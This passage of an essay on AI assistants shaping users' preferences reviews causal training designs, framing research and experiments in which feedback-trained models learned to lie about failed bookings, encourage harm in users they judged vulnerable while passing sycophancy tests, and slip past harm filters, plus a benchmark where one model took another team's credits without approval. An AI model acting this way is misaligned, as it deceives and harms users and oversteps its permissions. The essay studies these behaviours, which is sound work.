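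Preferences that the person may never hold can also rule out an option. Suppose the system had a third option, showing Bob a guide to checking sources. Ordinary Bob scores the guide at 12 and being left alone at 10, so he prefers the guide. The conspiracy theorist scores them at −110 and −100, so he vetoes the guide. Yet Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist only if the system exposes him, which it isn't going to do.

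The rule could be less blunt if people could say directly which changes in themselves they would welcome. The model doesn't allow this, because it represents a person's attitude to influence only through the scores she gives to actions. Carroll and colleagues expect that in many settings doing nothing will be the only policy that passes, and they think this may be a reason to reconsider whether to build the system at all.

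## Use with language models

Carroll and colleagues' rules require a list of the states a person can be in and the probability that each action will move her from one to another. Developers of a chat assistant have only conversations and ratings, so they would have to apply the designs to the process that turns a reply into a rating.

### From a reply to a rating

In its simplest form, the causal chain is:

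Reply → rater's beliefs and mood → rating → change to the assistant

A second arrow runs directly from the reply to the rating, because a person also judges a reply by standards it hasn't affected. Her beliefs and mood can persist after the reply and affect how she rates later ones.

Suppose a user asks whether her plan for a café is sound. A candid reply would point out that the rent is too high, and she would rate it 6. A flattering reply would leave her sure of success, and she would rate it 8. If she read the flattering reply but had the doubts that the candid one would have given her, she would rate it 4. Ordinary training on her ratings favours the flattering reply by 8 to 6. A path-specific objective with the candid reply as its baseline uses the 4 instead of the 8, so it favours the candid reply by 6 to 4. However, the 4 is a hypothetical rating that nobody ever observes.

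The designs change different parts of the chain and need different measurements:

| Design | Change to the chain | What developers would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Cuts the arrow from the reply to the rater's beliefs and mood when calculating the score | Her rating of the reply with the beliefs and mood she would have had after a baseline reply |
| Current-preference evaluation | Cuts the same arrow by using her standards from before the reply | Those standards, before she reads anything |
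| Frozen or counterfactual preferences | Cuts the arrow from her actual beliefs and mood to the score, and uses a model's estimate instead | Ratings from people whom the assistant has not influenced |
| Decoupled approval | Keeps both arrows but credits the rating to an independently drawn reply | Her rating of a reply other than the one the assistant gave her |
| One-step reward | Cuts the arrows from her present beliefs and mood to later ratings | A forecast of how much the reply will help in the rest of the conversation |

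When decoupled approval is used in a chat, it is hard to keep the second reply from distorting its own rating, because the user has to read that reply before she can rate it.

The chain also leaves out why the user asked. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) set out what developers must assume to predict ratings for unrated replies. In one example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. Developers who ignore who is asking can credit the answers with ratings that are due to the experts' preferences. To avoid this, they would have to record such differences between users or assign prompts at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat expertise as something the user brings to the conversation. The designs in the table face a further problem, because the assistant's replies can change what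 the user brings to the next conversation.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on leaving the chain intact. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the assistant talked with the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations those users rated especially high or low. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

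The experiment had four settings:

- **Therapy.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rates the assistant highly for supporting this. The assistant learned to encourage it.
- **Booking.** The assistant's booking tool fails, which the user can't see. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about the trip.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who go ahead enjoy it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.
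- **Politics.** The user's question reveals an opinion. The assistant learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

In the therapy and politics settings, the assistant exploits wishes the user already has. In the booking setting, it gives her a false belief. The advice setting is closest to the problem the causal designs address, because the assistant changes what the user does and gains from her later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

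The original model had been through safety training and behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, but the harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

Each conversation had only one or two exchanges. Exploratory training on conversations of up to ten exchanges did not produce significantly more harm, but it was unstable. Because a therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, one-step training on the same ratings would have been identical. MONA, though successful against multi-step hacks, therefore offers no protection here unless the overseer's approval replaces the user's thumbs-up.

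In another version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harm. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage harm with them and behave appropriately with everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. This model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

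### What the mitigations did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before they could enter the training data. They tried basing the vetoes on a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in another version they also trained the assistant to avoid the vetoed replies. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, they caught most of the overt harm, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed. In the booking setting,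 the assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer the user away from making one.

The agent that learned to move blocks a little at a time evaded its tampering detector in a similar way. In both cases the filter changed which behaviour earned reward but left the path through the judge intact. Williams and colleagues did not test path-specific objectives or penalties on preference shifts, and they say it is unclear whether any such proposal would prevent harm without unrealistic assumptions. Their study also did not involve real users, though they argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give feedback like that used in the study.

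### When the assistant cannot tell users apart

An assistant can target vulnerable users only if something in the conversation identifies them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the conversation doesn't reveal what each user wants in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. They varied, from 0 to 50%, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

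They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, in which the community had already decided whether the writer was at fault. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of users seeking validation, the model became 3 to 4 points more likely to clear a writer who was at fault. It still distinguished writers who were at fault from those who weren't at least as well as before, but it had become more likely to clear both groups.

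Asking the model for honesty did not measurably protect users from undeserved endorsements. These rose by 11 points for writers who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request. When Zhang and colleagues told the model each user's goal during training, it mostly targeted users who sought validation, endorsing them at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault.

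In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated users' reactions as the reward with ratings from a model that read the whole conversation but wasn't given the user's private goal. Its instructions didn't mention agreement. Undeserved endorsements of people who asked for honesty were still 13 points higher after training with 50% validation seekers than after training with none, compared with 17 points higher under the original reward. The conversation included the users' responses, and the model's ratings correlated strongly with the users' reactions. An outside judge therefore doesn't remove the causal path from the agent's actions through the user to the reward if the judge's input includes the user's reactions.

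Zhang and colleagues also tried penalising endorsements. The effect varied so much between training runs that they don't recommend it as a fix.

### The GPT-4o update

These controlled experiments used small models and simulated users. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved a commercial assistant with 500 million weekly users, but the evidence about it comes from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

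Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. If flattery raises approval, testing whether users like the model will not expose the flattery. Krueger and colleagues found a similar weakness in their experiments, where selection between learners brought back an incentive that one-step training had hidden.

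OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and reports no experiment that separates the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes. The episode is good evidence that user approval can favour sycophancy. It does not show that the model changed people in order to get better ratings from them later, since many users may already have liked being agreed with.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This approach, the opposite of one-step reward, could discourage flattery that users later regret, but it could also bring back the incentive to make users easier to satisfy.

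### How close current practice comes

No laboratory appears to have publicly said that it trains its assistants with path-specific objectives or decoupled approval. OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update and a detailed report from Meta mention neither, though some of Meta's methods resemble parts of the designs.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. Meta built models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, but found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often reacted at the end of a conversation, as Han and colleagues found with hearts, and gave no thumbs-up to the clarifying questions that had led to a good answer. Meta therefore took its main reward from trained annotators' judgements and used the predicted reactions only to help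 select training examples.

When an annotator rates somebody else's conversation, a reply that flatters the user doesn't directly flatter the annotator. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it. It can exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but it can't adapt to a particular annotator as it can to a user. This weakens but doesn't remove the path from the reply through the annotator to the rating.

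Meta also trained on one reply at a time, so it didn't have to simulate whole conversations. But it judged each new version by how much users engaged with it over seven days. A chatbot that made people want to talk to it more during that week would look like an improvement, even though no single training step had rewarded the change.

The Meta report also has figures on how a frozen model of people's preferences goes out of date. One reward model agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from September 2024, the newest batch in its training data. On the October batch, which it hadn't trained on, agreement fell to 57.2%. The conversations and the chatbots were also different, so the drop doesn't measure how fast human preferences change.

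### Causal edits inside the models

Two methods from 2026 apply the mathematics of direct and indirect effects to language models, but neither addresses changes in the user. One corrects biases in how a model scores replies, and the other in how a model reports its answers.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, start from the fact that reward models often prefer a long or attractively formatted answer to a correct one. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with five features of a reply:

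- its length
- its number of paragraphs
- its overlap with the words of the prompt
- its exclamation marks
- its bold text

They set these neurons to their typical values for both of the replies that the reward model is comparing. The remaining difference in score is an estimate of the controlled direct effect, like the effect of Pearl's drug when every patient takes the same dose of aspirin. They also tried copying the neurons' values from one reply to the other, which corresponds to a natural direct effect, but typical values worked better.

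The method changes fewer than 2% of the neurons. The table gives results for two small reward models, in percent. The last column shows how often a Llama model trained on each reward model's judgements beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, after a correction for length.

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Llama's wins on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, unedited | 88.96 | 67.95 | 37.53 |
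| GRM, edited | 89.13 | 68.55 | 41.89 |
| FsfairX, unedited | 86.68 | 71.33 | 37.78 |
| FsfairX, edited | 86.80 | 71.24 | 39.49 |

The changes in accuracy are tiny, and one is negative. The gains on AlpacaEval are clearer, with the edited GRM scoring slightly higher than a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which reached 40.63. A simple length penalty raised GRM's score further, to 44.49, but reduced the Llama model's win rate before length correction from 47.47% to 40.18%.

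In the rating chain, this method alters the direct arrow from the reply to the predicted rating. Suppose a flattering reply has convinced the café owner that her plan is sound, and she honestly gives the reply a high rating. A reward model that ignored bold text and exclamation marks would still learn to predict high ratings for flattery.

The second method deals with influence in the opposite direction, from the user to the model. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) want a model to change its answer when a user provides evidence, but not when the user merely insists. In their test, the model sees clues of known strength about a hidden fact that is either true or false. The user then disagrees with the model. The prompt specifies how reliable the user is, which determines whether the disagreement should count as evidence.

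The method runs the model twice. The first run uses a version of the prompt without the pressure but with all the evidence. The second uses the full prompt, but the researchers replace the internal activity that determines the answer with the activity from the first run. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| Method | Resists pressure | Updates on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 28% | 88% |
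| Fine-tuning only to resist pressure | 100% | 1% |
| Two runs | 100% | 100% |
| One run, with a small trained component | 73% | 97% |

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, three models gave in to insistent users 58 to 90% of the time, and the two-run method prevented this every time. But the method requires someone to write a version of the prompt without the pressure. Yang and Yeung say this is hard when the same words contain both pressure and evidence, and they present the perfect scores as an upper bound for a case where the two can be separated.

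The second run combines the full prompt with internal activity from a prompt without pressure, a combination that never occurs naturally. A path-specific objective for the café owner needs a similar combination, in which she reads the flattering reply but keeps the doubts that the candid one would have given her. Researchers can copy activity from one run of a network to another, but they can't do this with a person.

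### From a training incentive to a learned habit

Even if developers removed the training incentive, an assistant might still influence people in the ways the developers wanted to prevent. The theorem on control incentives describes an optimal agent, but a language model starts with habits from the text it was trained on and earlier rounds of training, and a new objective may leave these in place.

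Before Zhang and colleagues trained it, the Qwen model cleared 34% of the writers who were at fault. After training with no validation-seeking users, it cleared 34 to 36%. Without those users, training gave the model no extra reason to endorse people, but it didn't make the model more candid. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding users who reward the model for challenging them, which goes beyond removing an incentive.

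Nie and colleagues at Meta found that a chatbot's habit can grow even when it isn't directly rewarded. They removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Another possibility is that the reward favoured emojis indirectly, because they accompany a cheerful tone that the reward model could still detect.

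A model can also carry habits into situations where they were never rewarded. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned on one topic consistently carried over to other topics in the same setting, and often to different settings. An assistant might therefore learn to flatter users in casual chats and then flatter those who ask for medical advice, even if the developers had removed the incentive from its medical training.

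The model's explanations may not reveal the problem. When Williams and colleagues had their trained therapy assistant reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Asking a model what it prefers also has limits. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) concludes that consistent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model's behaviour elsewhere.

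A more direct test is to change whether an action is useful and see whether the model still takes it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on seven office and computing tasks that each had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without approval. The researchers varied whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it helped and whether the official procedure worked.

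The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. When the shortcut was allowed, models took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and below 1% if it was useless. Blocking the official procedure raised the use of forbidden shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs. Telling models that the task was critical made no difference.

These results suggest that what an action achieves affects whether current models take it, which gives some support to analysing their incentives. But the benchmark changes how useful an action is within a task, not what earned reward in training, and none of its tasks involves changing a user's preferences. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that the benchmark doesn't identify a model's motives.

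Models can also respond differently to the same incentive, and a causal diagram of the task would not show the difference. In the budget task with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from the other team and said that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

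## When every way of presenting a choice changes the decision

Most of the designs score an agent by the preferences of a user it has not influenced, such as the user as she was last week or as she would have been without the agent. This works for her taste in books but less well for a choice she has never considered, because she may have no view until somebody describes the options, and the description may determine what she decides. How much this matters depends on how often wording changes a decision.

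### How much wording changes decisions

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes, but with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance of no deaths and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

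Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life matters less the further the outcome already is from that point. As a rough calculation, suppose the value of saving a number of lives is the square root of that number, and losing them has the same value with a minus sign. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the sure programme looks better. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, the certain loss of 400 is worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

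Medical decisions show the same pattern. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) gave 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians statistics on two treatments for lung cancer and asked them to imagine that they had the disease. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and its aftermath, and 34 were alive after five years. All 100 survived radiation therapy, but 22 were alive after five years. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* reports that 18% preferred radiation when they read how many people survived, and 44% when they read how many died. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients.

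Larger studies have found a smaller but clear effect. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) put the disease problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries. In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, from the same survey, 66% of people who read about lives saved chose the sure programme, compared with 37% of those who read about deaths. The gap was 18 percentage points in the Czech Republic and 41 in Australia.

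These figures also suggest how many people the wording does not affect. Each participant saw only one version, but if describing lives saved never pushes anyone away from the sure programme, the gap between the two groups is the share of people whose decision depends on the wording. That share was half in the original experiment and about 30% in 2020. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, counts only about a quarter of participants as showing no effect, but that is the share who chose against the majority in each version. Many people in the majority would probably have chosen the same programme under the other wording.

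Some kinds of framing have little effect. Kühberger reports that meta-analyses of messages stressing either the benefits of doing something or the drawbacks of not doing it find very small and mostly insignificant effects. Describing ground beef as 80% lean or 20% fat matters less, or not at all, once people can taste it. In Rachev and colleagues' survey, the effect was smaller among people who already knew the disease problem. *Reference-Point Theory* adds that the size of the effect depends on, among other things, whether people have to give reasons for their choice.

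Changes of wording therefore affect a substantial minority of decisions, but not all, when the question is unfamiliar and people have no settled preference. An assistant may have more influence than these experiments suggest. The experimenters gave everyone the same two descriptions, whereas an assistant that predicts people well could find the description that works on a particular person. An assistant also has to choose which facts to stress, which Kühberger calls emphasis framing. Kühberger points out that people who respond to it need not be irrational, because descriptions that stress different facts are not equivalent.

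### Looking for a neutral presentation

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue that people often lack well-formed preferences, so framings, defaults and starting points inevitably influence their choices. They conclude that some paternalism is unavoidable and institutions should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

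An essay in Cato Unbound objects that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a framing, because it leaves readers to discuss only which kind they want. The objection has some force, since whoever describes the options doesn't have to aim for a particular decision. The designs that remove incentives rely on this difference between describing options and steering the choice.

Tversky and Kahneman note that people would choose consistently if they converted every description into the same form, such as a survival rate. That form isn't necessarily neutral, though. About 18% of people like those in the lung cancer study would prefer radiation if hospitals always gave survival rates, compared with about 44% if hospitals always gave death rates.

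Occasionally, one presentation is clearly better than another. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% gambled on the gain and took the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That combination is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the two combinations added up, all of them chose the better one.

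An assistant has a good reason to show the combined figures, because everyone who sees them agrees about which option is better. No wording of the disease and cancer problems produces this agreement. Surgery is better after five years but worse in the first weeks, so someone whose choice changes with the wording hasn't made an obvious mistake either time.

*Constructive Alignment* questions whether there is an existing preference for a framing to distort. It reviews research suggesting that people often form a preference only when asked for it. They may favour different options depending on whether they choose between them, rate them or price them, and the order of survey questions affects the answers. On this view, asking someone what she wants helps to form her preference. The review also finds that making a choice changes later preferences most often when the original ones were weak or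 uncertain.

When every wording of a choice affects the user's decision, the assistant's possible wordings are like the posts in Holtman's feed, which change the user's opinions whichever ones the feed picks. Changing the assistant's objective cannot remove the causal arrow from the wording to the user's decision.

### Two plans and three framings

As an illustration with invented numbers, take an assistant that describes two treatment plans to its user and recommends one. Plan S has a sure but moderate benefit, and plan R is riskier but could achieve more. The assistant can describe the results as gains, as losses or in a plain table. The description affects her attitude to risk, and she then rates the recommendation out of ten:

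| Framing | Her approval of S | Her approval of R |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 8 | 5 |
| Losses | 4 | 7 |
| Plain table | 6 | 5.5 |

An assistant that maximises her approval recommends S and describes the results as gains, which earns 8. It has a control incentive on her attitude to risk, because the same recommendation would earn only 4 if she had the attitude that the loss framing produces.

A path-specific objective treats her attitude as delicate. It scores each plan by the approval she would give it after a baseline framing, whichever framing the assistant really uses:

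| Baseline | Score of S | Score of R | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 8 | 5 | S |
| Losses | 4 | 7 | R |
| Plain table | 6 | 5.5 | S |
| Equal mix of all three | 6.0 | 5.83 | S |
| 20% gains, 60% losses, 20% table | 5.2 | 6.3 | R |

The assistant has no incentive to change her attitude under any of these baselines, but the designers' choice of baseline now determines the recommendation. Mixing the framings doesn't solve this, because the result still depends on which framings they include and how they weight them. An equal mix of gains and losses alone gives both plans exactly 6, so the table tips the result towards S in the equal mix of three. If the gain framing and the table share the remaining weight equally, R wins when the loss framing has more than about 37%.

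The three kinds of baseline that Farquhar and colleagues suggest all have this problem. A policy baseline requires a trusted adviser to imitate, and that adviser would have to use some framing. A state baseline requires knowing how the user's attitude would develop by itself, which depends on the leaflets and websites she would read. A fixed baseline requires her attitude to these plans before the conversation, which she may not have formed yet.

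The designers could at least base the weights on how doctors already describe treatments. For example, if six in ten doctors describe such treatments by their losses, the last row of the table would match what patients already hear. The assistant's recommendations would then be just as slanted as current practice.

The assistant also has to put its recommendation into words. All three framings earn the same score, so its choice may depend on a habit the model picked up from its training text, or on a small term in the reward that the designers kept for another purpose. If training deducts a hundredth of a point for every ten words, the assistant will use the shortest framing. If that is the gain framing, every user will get it, although nobody chose it for its effect on them.

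The assistant may present a choice in a different framing from the one used to calculate its score. With losses as the baseline framing, the assistant recommends R and scores itself 7. If it happens to describe the results as gains, the user gives R only 5, and she would have given S an 8. The designers can prevent this mismatch by requiring the assistant to use the baseline framing, but then they are openly choosing the wording for her.

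A leftover reward, such as a penalty on the length of the whole conversation, can also bring the incentive back. If the gain framing reassures the user and she therefore asks fewer questions, a path runs from the wording through her state of mind to the reward, which gives the assistant a reason to reassure her. A penalty on the number of words in a reply doesn't create this incentive, because the length of a reply doesn't depend on the user's state of mind.

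### How the other designs cope

A frozen model of the user's preferences reflects how the designers framed their questions. It will predict that she prefers S if their questionnaire described results as gains, and R if it described them as losses. The effect of one question may last as long as the designers use the model.

Asking her both ways doesn't fully solve the problem, because the first question can influence her answer to the second. Holtman describes a similar problem for feeds. Designers could keep earlier posts from contaminating the data by learning from only one post per user, but they would then have far less data and would have to pool many users to estimate what any one of them thinks. If each person answers only one question, designers can learn how a group responds to each framing, but not how a particular user would have answered the other question.

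A user's counterfactual preferences, the ones she would have had without the assistant, also depend on framing. She would have learned about the plans from a doctor or a leaflet instead, and to predict her preferences, the designers have to decide which doctor or leaflet to imagine.

Decoupled approval fails if the assistant writes its own queries, because its proof assumes that any distortion of the user's answer is the same for every query. If the assistant samples a plan and a framing together and asks about both, the query "S, described as gains" scores 8, more than any other. Training then makes that combination more likely, as it would under ordinary approval, even though the assistant sampled the query independently of its action.

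The designers can fix this by having a separate process word every query in the same way. The proof then holds again, provided that "true approval" means approval under that wording. But the assistant still learns to recommend S if the wording describes gains and R if it describes losses. Choosing the wording at random gives the averages from the equal mix, 6.0 for S and 5.83 for R. The separate process would also have to control what the user reads just before the query, because the assistant's framing there could affect how she judges the two plans.

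One-step reward doesn't help, because describing S in terms of gains earns 8 immediately, so even a myopic assistant does it. If the designers replace the user's rating with an overseer's forecast, the overseer still has to read a description of the plans, and its wording can affect the forecast.

Rules that compare an assistant's action with inaction lose their reference point when every way of presenting a choice changes the decision. If the assistant stays silent, the user will still hear about her options from somewhere else, or receive the hospital's default treatment. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to say in practice what doing nothing means, and recommend extra caution about influence where this is especially hard.

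Constrained real-time reward, for example, allows the assistant to do only what leaves her preferences as they would have been without it. If she would otherwise have read a leaflet, the assistant must reproduce the effect of the leaflet's framing, whether it described losses or gains.

Unambiguous desirability requires a plan to be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the patient could come to hold. If the hospital's default, which she gets when the assistant does nothing, is one of the two treatments, only that treatment passes. When the default is S, R fails because the gain framing would lead her to rate S at 8 and R at 5. When the default is R, S fails because the loss framing would lead her to rate R at 7 and S at 4. If the default is no treatment, which she would rate at 0 under any of these preferences, both plans pass. The rule then can't choose between them,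 because each is better by some set of preferences she could come to hold.

### Rewarding an explanation without rewarding persuasion

So far the assistant has recommended a plan. If the user decides for herself instead, the assistant can affect the result only by influencing what she thinks. An objective that excludes this path gives every description the same score, including a false one, as happened with Sahbane and colleagues' signaller.

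The designers could instead reward the assistant separately for what the user understands, and treat only her attitude to risk as delicate. For example, they could ask her afterwards how many people survive each treatment and how many die. Someone who has read that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation can work out that 10 die, so any accurate description should lead to about equally good answers. The assistant would then have an incentive to be accurate, but not to choose one accurate framing over another.

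This works only if a framing carries no information. Rachev and colleagues mention a family of theories on which framings do carry information, because people draw conclusions from how someone chooses to describe a situation. A patient whose doctor says that 90 out of 100 people survive surgery may take this as a hint that the doctor recommends it. If the doctor does recommend it, the patient has learned something, and it is reasonable for her to respond to the framing. Kühberger similarly argues that framing effects reflect useful ways of making decisions and not simply irrationality.

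On this account, an assistant with no incentive to change its user's preferences could mislead people in a new way. If it chooses the gain framing out of habit, the wording isn't a hint, but a user who is used to human advisers may still take it as a recommendation. She would then draw a false conclusion from a true statement that nobody designed to mislead her. The assistant could warn her not to read anything into its choice of words, but people may still do so.

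### Influence that is foreseen but not intended

Farquhar and colleagues interpret an agent with a path-specific objective as one that does not intend to use the delicate state. This draws on the distinction between intending and foreseeing a harm in moral philosophy. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm can be permissible if one only foresees it, even where it would be wrong to intend it. A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve her pain, knowing that it could shorten her life, but may not give it in order to kill her.

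Suppose the assistant can predict its user perfectly. It knows that she will choose S if it describes gains and R if it describes losses. Its objective gives no credit for either decision, and it describes gains because that framing is shorter. One can defend the assistant by arguing that it foresees its influence on her but does not intend it, and that only intended influence adapts to resistance. If she distrusted the positive description and asked how many people die, an assistant whose objective rewarded S would have a reason to steer her back to it, perhaps with a story about a patient who did well. The assistant without that incentive would just answer her question.

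Another part of the defence is that every available wording would have had some effect. It would be unreasonable to blame an adviser for an influence she could not have avoided, and foreseeing it doesn't make it avoidable. A doctor who has known a patient for twenty years may also be able to predict how the patient will react to each description, and few people would want the doctor to know the patient less well.

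But the doctrine of double effect requires more than a lack of bad intentions. The intended good must be important enough to justify the harm, and on many versions the person must also choose a less harmful way of achieving it if there is one. The doctor can justify the morphine because nothing safer will relieve the pain, but the assistant had two other framings that would have served its objective almost as well. If R would have been better for the user, saving a few words is a poor reason for describing S in a way that made her choose it. A doctor who knew that her wording would determine a patient's decision about surgery, but chose her words without thought, would be careless at best.

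Scale makes this worse. If the effect in the 2020 survey carried over to real decisions, an assistant that used the same framing in a million conversations would change about 300,000 decisions in the same direction. One doctor's framing affects far fewer people, and the effects of different doctors' framings partly cancel out.

The objection is strongest when one of the decisions is clearly worse for the user, because the assistant then ignores a harm it can foresee. Rewarding the assistant for leading her to the better decision would restore the path through her preferences. It would also require the designers to say which decision is better, a judgement they adopted the path-specific objective to avoid. An assistant with no incentive to manipulate the user can therefore still fail to take care of her, but this doesn't mean the designers should go back to maximising approval, under which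 the assistant would use her attitude to risk to increase its own reward.

Designers can take some precautions without ranking the decisions. They could require the assistant to show the user more than one framing whenever it predicts that different framings would lead to different decisions, and to tell her that the wording may affect her choice. McNeil and colleagues suggest that awareness of these effects among physicians and patients could help reduce bias. This rule uses the assistant's predictions without rewarding it for any particular decision by the user. However, the assistant would still have to put one framing first, and the warning itself might affect her decision.

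Choosing the framing at random would prevent a million users from all being pushed the same way. But if a patient's decision depends on the wording, chance would then determine her treatment. That may be fairer than letting the model's usual wording determine it, but few patients would think of the decision as their own.

Alternatively, an institution could choose the framing. *Constructive Alignment* separates the AI's action, which its policy determines, from the "interaction structure", which designers and institutions determine. The interaction structure covers how a system presents information, frames options and asks for input. A hospital could publish a standard description of each treatment, require the assistant to use it and revise it if many patients regretted their choices. Patients would know who was responsible for the description, even though it wouldn't be neutral.

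This separation is easier to maintain with a printed form than in a conversation, because when an assistant writes its own replies, the wording is part of its action. A hospital can standardize the first paragraph, but it can't anticipate every follow-up question, and a reassuring answer to one could undo that paragraph's effect.

### Influence that does not follow the reward

Changing the numbers in the illustration shows what removing the incentive still achieves. If the user's approval of R under the loss framing rises from 7 to 9, an assistant that maximises approval switches from describing S as gains to describing R as losses, because 9 exceeds the 8 it would get for S. An assistant with a path-specific objective and the plain table as its baseline still recommends S and has no new reason to use the loss framing. It still influences her, but the direction of its influence no longer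 depends on which framing earns the most approval.

This protects her from one thing she has good reason to fear in an adviser who can predict her. If a clinic added 3 points to the reward for recommending R, the assistant would recommend R, which would then score 8.5 against 6. But the assistant would gain nothing by making her more willing to take risks so that she accepted the recommendation. The clinic's bias would show in the recommendation, which she or someone else could challenge more easily than a change in her own attitude.

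The protection depends on the causal graph being right. If the designers overlook the path from a reassuring description to a shorter conversation, the assistant will have a reason to reassure her. Armstrong and Gorman's game showed that the same behaviour can return even without such a path, if a learned model of her approval bases its predictions on something that is only correlated with her changed attitude.

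It also depends on stability, and the framing experiments are evidence against it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be stable because people already face pressure from many directions, but that reason doesn't apply to a patient who is hearing about two treatments for the first time. If an ordinary description is enough to make her choose the treatment that is worse for her, her preferences between the two aren't stable.

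An assistant that is not rewarded for influencing people can still influence them all in the same direction. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of content that most interests someone with a certain worldview and also happens to radicalise her. They call such effects incentivised side effects and leave them to future work. Framing could have a similar side effect. If the clearest description of two treatments also happened to make people choose the riskier one, an assistant rewarded for clarity would lead patient after patient to choose it. Its reward would not depend on their decisions, so training would not correct the pattern.
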